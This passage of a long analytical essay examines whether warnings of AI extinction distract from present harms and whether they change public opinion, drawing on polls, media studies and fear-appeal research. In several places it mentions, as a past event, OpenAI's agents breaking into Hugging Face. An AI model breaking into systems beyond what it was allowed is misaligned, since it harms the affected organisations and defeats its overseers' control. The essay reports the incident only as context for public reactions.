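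Comparing the existential headlines with no headlines also doesn't test the displacement that critics worry about. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a faulty welfare algorithm. A closer test would compare people who read five headlines about extinction with people who read three about extinction and two about present harms, and record which articles each group chose to open.

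The experiments showed participants five headlines once, so they can't establish what years of such coverage do. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, so the experiments also didn't test how the headlines affect editors deciding what to print or ministers deciding what to regulate. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the experiments, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". This wording is more careful than the article's title and closer to what she and Gilardi found.

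### Space in the news

News about AI still covers present harms alongside the risk of extinction. Among the articles on AI's harms in Allaham and colleagues' sample, about 7% covered existential risks, while 13.6% covered privacy, 13.0% covered discrimination and bias, and about a quarter covered economic risks such as job losses.

Environmental harm got much less coverage, at 1.86%, so extinction was covered nearly four times as much as the electricity and water that AI uses. Right-leaning outlets covered extinction more than left-leaning ones did and the environment less (0.7% of articles against 2.4%). This pattern is consistent with talk of extinction drawing attention from environmental harm, but right-leaning outlets may simply be less interested in the environment.

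*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) tracks the debate in the Swedish press. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. Those about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks more modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which one topic gains coverage and the other loses it. Both can gain coverage when interest in AI is growing this fast. But coverage of present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and we can't tell by counting articles whether it would have.

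### Laws and government institutes

Talk of extinction has reached governments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists the international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which the governor later vetoed.

The British AI Safety Institute looks at first like a case of distraction. When Sunak founded it in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, The Independent reports. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, he wrote that it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). A written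 statement published by the UK Parliament describes the security priorities as ones the team had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise.

Bias lost its place, but it is doubtful that extinction replaced it. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms. Kyle cited national security and the economy as reasons for the change, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as wanting to "unleash AI and grow the economy". A critic might reply that years of talk about extinction had already taught officials to think of safety as a matter of weapons and runaway machines, which made bias easy to drop. That could be true, but none of Kyle's stated reasons support it.

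*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes three groups who compete to influence governments: people who warn of extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and scholars who stress present harms. Arguments about distraction tend to leave out the people who want to speed AI up, though Kyle sounded most like them. In the United States, too, the government sounds most like this group. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome, and says such efforts may have limited the number of states passing them. Fear of a federal lawsuit, rather than talk of extinction, could lead a state to give up on a law against biased hiring software.

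American states have passed far more laws about present harms than about catastrophe. In 2025 they enacted 144 AI laws, up from 99 the year before, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Sixty-seven restricted deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI), while California and New York passed prominent laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to prepare safety reports. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 34 states then introduced close to 100 bills about chatbots, at least a dozen of which became law. Illinois became only the third state with a law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced models.

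These counts are an imperfect measure of attention, because legislators may spend more time on one contested bill about advanced models than on ten about deepfakes, which hardly anybody defends. "Present harms" is also a broad category, and sixty-seven laws about deepfakes do not help someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm.

Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract from present harms. He vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller, specialised models, and signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. Their co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. His position is a reason to check their examples, and Newsom's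 record does support their argument.

*Nature*'s editors thought that talk of extinction encourages investment. Funding for generative AI did increase nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while that talk was spreading. This doesn't show that the talk caused the increase, because ChatGPT could have caused both by showing investors that AI could make money and showing everyone else how fast it was improving.

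### Research papers and money

The strongest case that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms comes from trends in AI research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, papers on AI safety rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. The share on AI ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and similar harms, stayed at roughly 5 to 7%. At the mainstream machine learning and language conferences, which exclude the three devoted to ethics, it had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

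Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed ethics, and safety papers did overtake ethics papers in 2025. But the number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, while the conferences tripled in size. Safety and ethics together grew from about 5% of all papers to about 12%, so most of safety's gain in share came from other machine-learning research, not from ethics.

The growth of safety research has also had little to do with extinction. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Nearly three-quarters were about understanding what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Some of this work also helps with present harms, for instance by making a chatbot less likely to produce abuse.

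Silva's better argument is about definitions more than numbers. AI companies publish safety frameworks that oblige them to act when a model crosses a threshold, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Most of these frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it. If a model treats Black users worse, a typical framework doesn't require the company to do anything. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract. Some researchers who found that filters against toxic language harm speakers of African American English published this as ethics research, even though the filters are a safety measure.

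Some of that separation arises because Silva and Oduro instructed their models to classify most studies of social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the vocabulary of the 254 papers about race. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This shows that the fields define harm differently, but not that attention to extinction caused the difference.

Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations in 6,442 papers stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. If researchers rarely cross over, safety probably didn't grow by recruiting people who had worked on bias, though it may have attracted students who would otherwise have chosen ethics.

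There is much less evidence about funding. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that the Future of Life Institute has received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, a very large sum for this field. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI ethics organisations have also continued to receive funding. To show that extinction risk drew money away from present harms, we would need to know what the donors would otherwise have funded, and a person who gives a fortune to prevent extinction might never have considered funding research on bias.

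### Whether the two causes compete

Some work can reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does now can make other existential risks worse. For example, two governments may find it harder to avoid a nuclear war if fake videos destroy the trust between them. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, suggest that dealing with today's problems could help prevent extinction. An outside auditor with access to a model could test whether it shows racial bias and whether it would help someone build a weapon.

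Other work addresses only present harms or only the risk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might do nothing to stop a superintelligent machine. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many to assign to such work.

How to divide inspectors between bias and extinction depends on how big each danger is, and the two sides mainly disagree about that. If extinction is not a real risk, assigning even one inspector to it is a waste. If there is a 10% chance of it, moving some inspectors over from bias isn't a distraction, even though bias gets less attention. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) defends the first view, arguing that after 60 years neither machines that repeatedly improve themselves nor machines that strategically pursue the wrong goals have appeared, while job losses and concentrated power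 are already here. The claim about wrong goals has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

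## Whether warnings of catastrophe change minds or lead to action

Campaigners hope that warnings of extinction will persuade the public, because voters have some influence over how a government divides its money and inspectors. A warning can have five effects that people often confuse. Someone who hears it may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, worry about it, give it priority over other issues, support a policy to prevent it, or take action, such as by writing to a legislator.

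Belief, fear, support for a policy and political action can each occur without the others. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The thought frightens her when a pollster brings it up, and she would gladly vote for safety tests. But she chooses her candidate for his health care plans and has never spoken to anyone in politics about AI. Whether she counts as persuaded depends on whether one looks at her opinions or her actions.

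### What Americans tell pollsters

When pollsters raise the possibility, most Americans agree that AI might destroy humanity. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely this was, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a mid-September 2026 poll for *Politico*, Public First asked 2,064 adults how large the risk was. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes this combined 63% as "about two-thirds" who "warn of moderate risk". That description groups people who think extinction is almost certain with people who may have meant a chance of one in fifty.

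Far fewer people think of AI unprompted. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports on surveys that asked Americans to name the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory, which campaigns to raise this awareness, doesn't think the 34% means much by itself, because it surveyed only 300 people on Prolific and some gave careless answers. The increase is more informative, since chance alone would seldom produce a rise from 24% to 34% between two samples of that size.

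How worried people say they are also depends on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. People can easily say they are somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen, so the 38% who were "very concerned" are probably a better measure of fear. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

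Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and 52% in August 2023. It has hardly changed since, despite three years of public warnings. But a question about daily life may not measure fear of extinction, and Pew conducted the 2026 survey before the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

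People can also believe in a danger without worrying much about it. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Yet in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for the polling company Gallup that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, is puzzled by a similar gap in a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 22% of Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life. Wilson argues that at least 22% should have worried a lot. That may be right, but many smokers also expect smoking to shorten their lives and don't worry about it every day.

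AI ranks much lower when people weigh it against other issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' concerns shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that people in the United States and four European countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in June 2025.

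The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and the economy. We can't tell from these ratings which of these goals people would give up for another.

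Support for a policy depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. The table compares five questions from September and October 2026. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Pollster and source | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (The Blaze) | Pausing AI development to reduce risks, or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue |
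| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Slowing AI down would be good, or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for AI companies, from stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
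| Quinnipiac University Poll | Requiring independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The 48% who want a pause and the 30% who want to stop don't necessarily conflict. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which some people who would choose a pause over carrying on probably prefer. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), a YouGov poll from the same month, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The 86% support for safety standards is the most impressive figure because the question mentions a downside, although it doesn't mention China.

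Polls are least useful for measuring action, because people report what they think, not what they do. People who fear AI may still use chatbots, just as a driver can want stricter speed limits and still drive to work, so SmarterArticles puts too much weight on the YouGov finding that 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Comments that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, made to the Associated Press are better evidence of inaction. He fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and mentioned the robots in *Terminator*, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

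### Articles that changed opinions

Polls can't show whether warnings caused any of this worry. An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 offers better evidence. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans who roughly matched the census in age, sex, education, region and race. Everybody read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group read nothing more, and the others read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, such as health care, public safety and schools. The table shows how much each article changed responses on scales from 1 to 7.

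| Opinion | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a good effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

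(The second and third rows are identical in the published text, which may be a copying error.) The article on risks moved beliefs about AI's effects twice as far as the article on benefits did. But it raised support for regulation by only about a fifth of a point, perhaps because many people already supported regulation.

This result has two problems as evidence about warnings of catastrophe. The article on risks described serious mistakes, unfeeling robots and surveillance, not extinction. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so it may have ended up with more impatient people than the other two groups.

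A single sentence of warning changes opinion much less. Bingaman and colleagues told some people that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of this group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence and 59% of people who read a hopeful one. Pictures of menacing film robots had no detectable effect on opinion.

Earlier tests used real warnings of extinction but weaker methods. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports ten surveys of 50 people each that the Existential Risk Observatory ran. Participants read a news article or watched a video about the risk of human extinction from AI. Before and after, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century and listed possible causes of extinction. The average estimate rose from 13.5%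 to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up.

Those high percentages may partly reflect when the question was asked, since people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will almost certainly think of AI when asked what might cause extinction. The study also had no control group.

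Wilson's own pilot study is weaker still. He had 100 people each read one of four short explanations of catastrophic risk, then asked whether it had affected their concern. In response, 79% said their concern had increased, but the scale offered three levels of increased concern (slightly, moderately or much more), one of decreased concern, and "unchanged". People are also often poor judges of what changed their minds, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who were probably inclined to answer favorably.

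### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He summarised the argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after.

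The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The mean answer rose by about six points after the talk, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. This exaggerates the change, because the median jumps 20 points as soon as the middle person's answer crosses from one range to the next.

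| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One participant had heard nothing about the subject before. Newcomers changed their estimates most, as expected of people hearing the arguments for the first time. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have responded to Kestin's objections, but only two experts lowered their estimates, and everyone in that group was a self-described expert.

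The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can raise an interested listener's estimate, at least right after the talk. It provides little evidence about the public, because the respondents chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in Grace's survey. There was no control group, and 40 people who answered the first survey didn't complete the second. Soares also gave the talk and helped analyse its effect, though he and Kestin list most of these weaknesses.

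The audience also rated the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People didn't have to rank AI against anything else, so their answers show agreement rather than how highly they prioritize it. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people would take any action.

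### Messages that people find compelling

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 American adults. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth.

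Market researchers call this method MaxDiff. Its scores show how the six themes compare with each other, but not how strongly any of them moves people, so even the lowest-scoring theme could lead many people to protest. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk fails "to mobilize concern or action", but they didn't measure how concerned anyone was before or after, or whether anyone acted.

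Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly mostly because of one message, about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A better-written warning of extinction might also have scored higher.

The winning theme, jobs, may not lead to much political action either. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

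Several of the researchers work for organisations with an interest in the result. The Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations want stronger action on AI risks, and Blue State is an agency that runs campaigns. They take the danger seriously, so they have little reason to make warnings of extinction look bad. But they had already picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes after a survey in June, and people testing their own ideas can easily write livelier messages for the ones they favour without meaning to.

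Engagious, an American research firm, tested whole scripts in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. As they listened, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each moment. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to emerging problems, and only then to future catastrophe. It recommends ending with specific rules, including tests by the Department of Energy and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis.

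In the first round, the script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings about future dangers then no longer seemed like scaremongering.

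That is plausible, and it fits the view that people discount an interested party's warning. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. The firm doesn't report trying the scripts in another order, so its recommendation to begin with the present is still mostly its starting hypothesis. Its summary gives no number of participants, no scores and no sponsor.

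The study's participants also supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for safety tests may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely. They didn't believe an opposing script that promised, among other things, exponentially improving health and longevity. Longer life is also much of what people who recommend merging with machines promise.

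### Do people shun reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction warnings partly with terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. The theory holds that people manage their fear of death by holding on to beliefs that give life meaning, so a reminder of death makes them defend those beliefs more strongly. In a 1989 experiment, judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, compared with an average of $50 for the others. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will catch people's attention and then make them dismiss the message.

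Terror management theory once looked well supported. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found a moderate to large average effect. But such averages are too high if researchers don't publish experiments that find no effect. In 2022 the Many Labs 4 collaboration reported trying to repeat a classic 1994 experiment, in which Americans who had thought about death became more hostile to a critic of the United States. With 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories, the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect, whether or not the original authors had advised them. Defenders of the theory argued that the effect reappears when laboratories with too few participants are left out. They may be right, but other teams have also failed to find it, and an effect so hard to reproduce is unlikely to determine how a nation responds to a news story.

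The theory also doesn't clearly predict that warnings will fail. The classic experiments measure how harshly people treat someone who offends their values, not whether they ignore a danger they could avoid. Some of the team's own evidence suggests that reminders of death can engage people. The team reports that the AI stories that most engaged the public were about teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots.

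Their other explanations are that people understand exponential growth poorly and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The second fits the results better, because a parent can picture a child alone with a chatbot, while almost everyone can picture a machine taking over the world only as a scene from a film. It would also explain why the Hugging Face story worked so well for Engagious.

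### The same articles with different winners

Kestin and Soares conclude that a public event can change how people see the risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is an ineffective theme. Both could be right. Someone who attended the talk might raise their estimate of the risk from 20% to 30% and still choose a message about children as the most compelling of those Seismic tested. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is also compatible with Seismic's ranking.

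One experiment that asked the same people several kinds of question shows how much the measured effect of a warning depends on the question. The experiment, from an Oxford master's dissertation that Johanna summarises in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, had 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about catastrophic AI, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article did most to raise people's sense of risk. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk at the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also did most to raise support for a six-month pause in AI development.

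In Johanna's study, the frightening article clearly had the largest effect on perceived risk. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, but the differences between the three were too small to distinguish from chance. The frightening and hopeful articles also slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about the subject in the next six months.

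Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may also have affected the results. Still, it is one of the few controlled experiments whose articles warned of extinction.

Advice on how to talk about AI can differ for a similar reason. The FrameWorks Institute, which wants the public to understand that people can design AI to reduce bias, advises communicators to move away from presenting harms as inevitable. Soares wants people to believe that superintelligence would kill them. An article could achieve one of these goals and fail at the other.

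Polls can also seem to conflict because people interpret the word "AI" differently. In 2025, Americans split almost evenly when *Ipsos* asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, but Pew found far more concern than excitement when it asked about AI in daily life. The newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI* describes a repeat of one of these polls with 500 adults, followed by interviews that showed they weren't all judging the same thing. Someone who thinks of a navigation app and someone who thinks of a rogue superintelligence can give opposite answers without disagreeing.

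### What two alarming films did

A film might well have a larger effect than a headline, because it lasts much longer and has characters to care about. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. It shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of the survivors. President Ronald Reagan had seen it the month before and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, a conclusion that both supporters and opponents of new missiles could have shared.

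Trippenbach and colleagues say the film raised the salience of its subject and mobilised the public, citing research by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak. But William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their opinions about nuclear policy. A film can make people think about nuclear war more often without changing what they want the government to do. Most viewers presumably already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible.

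The large audience for *The Day After* also fits poorly with the idea that people reject reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that in 1983 people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on personal experience, and the fear of death then explains little.

Some of the research on *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, also measured whether viewers acted. In 2010 Jessica Nolan reported that people who had just seen the film knew more about global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their emissions than people who were about to see it. In a second study, she contacted viewers a month later and found that this willingness had not necessarily led to action.

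In a 2011 paper, Grant Jacobsen compared purchases of carbon offsets (payments that fund cuts in emissions elsewhere) in places within ten miles of a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* and in places further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in the nearer places relative to the others. He found little evidence that these customers bought offsets again a year later. Buying an offset online also takes only minutes, while pressing for a treaty takes years.

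Researchers could adapt Jacobsen's method to *The AI Doc* by comparing the number of calls to Congress about AI from districts where cinemas showed the film with the number from similar districts where they didn't. But the film sold so few tickets that any difference would be hard to detect. Many more people may have watched it on Netflix, but it reached every district there on the same day, leaving none for comparison, and the many other news stories about AI that month could also have prompted calls.

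## Whether offering a way out changes the effect of a warning

Kim Witte, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, developed a theory in the 1990s that suggests frightened people may stop listening to a warning if they see no way to protect themselves. If so, there is an important difference between *An Inconvenient Truth* and singularity films. Viewers worried about the climate could buy a carbon offset, but viewers who finish a singularity film worried about superintelligent machines, and convinced that people should merge with them, can't buy anything similar.

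### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Witte called her theory the *extended parallel process model*. It concerns fear appeals, messages that describe a serious and likely danger to persuade people to do something about it. She introduced it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some of these messages fail or even backfire. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how a person reacts:

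1. She judges the threat, which depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she does nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious, she judges efficacy, which has two parts. *Response efficacy* is her belief that the recommended action would work, and *self-efficacy* is her belief that she could carry it out.
3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, she tries to control the danger. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen puts some on.
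4. If the threat outweighs efficacy, she tries to control her fear instead. She avoids the subject, denies the danger or decides that somebody is trying to manipulate her.

Perceived threat determines how strongly people react to a warning, and perceived efficacy determines what kind of reaction they have. An easy remedy doesn't help if people don't feel threatened. In 1988, American officials urged 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but most people thought their own homes were safer than average, and few responded.

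As a warning makes a danger sound worse, people with moderate confidence in the remedy become more willing to use it, until they reach what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat starts to outweigh efficacy. After that, they give up on the remedy and start managing their fear. Human extinction is about as severe a threat as anyone can describe, so a film about it needs an unusually convincing remedy to persuade viewers to act.

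The theory fits political action less well than personal precautions such as wearing sunscreen. Witte classes angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear. But if enough neighbours protest, the government may close the reactor, which would control the danger. She was writing partly for officials who wanted to prevent "panic and/or outrage", and who would see a protest as a failure. Most of what an ordinary person can do about superintelligence is political, so a researcher who followed her classification might record a successful campaign as a way of controlling fear.

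### Evidence from fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw the frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group in following its advice.

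| Type of message | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| About health | 202 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
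| About other subjects | 43 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |

An efficacy statement assures people that the recommended action works, that they can do it, or both. Messages with such a statement had about twice the effect of messages without one. Messages without one still worked on average, although some theorists had predicted that they would backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired. They also tested three of other researchers' predictions from terror management theory, and the results supported none of them. This is another reason to doubt that mentioning death stops a warning from working.

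This doesn't completely contradict Witte. She and Mike Allen reported in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) that people responded most defensively to messages that aroused strong fear but gave them little sense that they could avert the danger. But a message can make some people defensive and still persuade more people than it puts off.

The finding on efficacy statements is weaker than it looks in the table because it rests mostly on comparisons between different experiments. A vaccine campaign can easily include an efficacy statement, since the vaccine works, but the campaign might have persuaded people without one. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) avoided this problem by counting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, which left six. In those, a threat changed what people did only when efficacy was high, as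 Witte would expect, but six experiments are very few for a dispute that has lasted decades. But a later analysis, *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), found that results did not vary with information about self-efficacy, one of Witte's two kinds of efficacy. Albarracín also worked on the 2015 analysis, so the conflicting results don't come from rival groups of researchers.

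Most of the evidence concerns health. Dental hygiene alone accounts for 14 of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, compared with 13 for the environment and society together. The 43 samples on subjects other than health had about the same average effect, which gives slight support for applying the findings to AI, but dental hygiene and superintelligence are very different subjects. One experiment from 1965 compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The effects were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively, but each came from fewer than 30 people, so they may be little more than noise.

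Researchers also seldom measure what people do after a warning. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covers 54 articles, and only one of them measured behaviour. In that experiment, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

### Merger as the recommended response

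In a message that combines a warning about AI with the prospect of merging with it, merging is the recommended protection, as sunscreen is in a warning about skin cancer. Self-efficacy should be close to zero for almost everyone, because healthy people can't get an implant and viewers can't sign up for the deeper merger that Kurzweil expects around 2045.

An advocate can raise self-efficacy, people's belief that they can carry out a remedy, by defining "merge" so loosely that anyone with a phone has already started. But response efficacy, their belief that the remedy works, then falls sharply, because hardly anybody thinks that owning a phone protects people from extinction. Both beliefs have to be about the same remedy.

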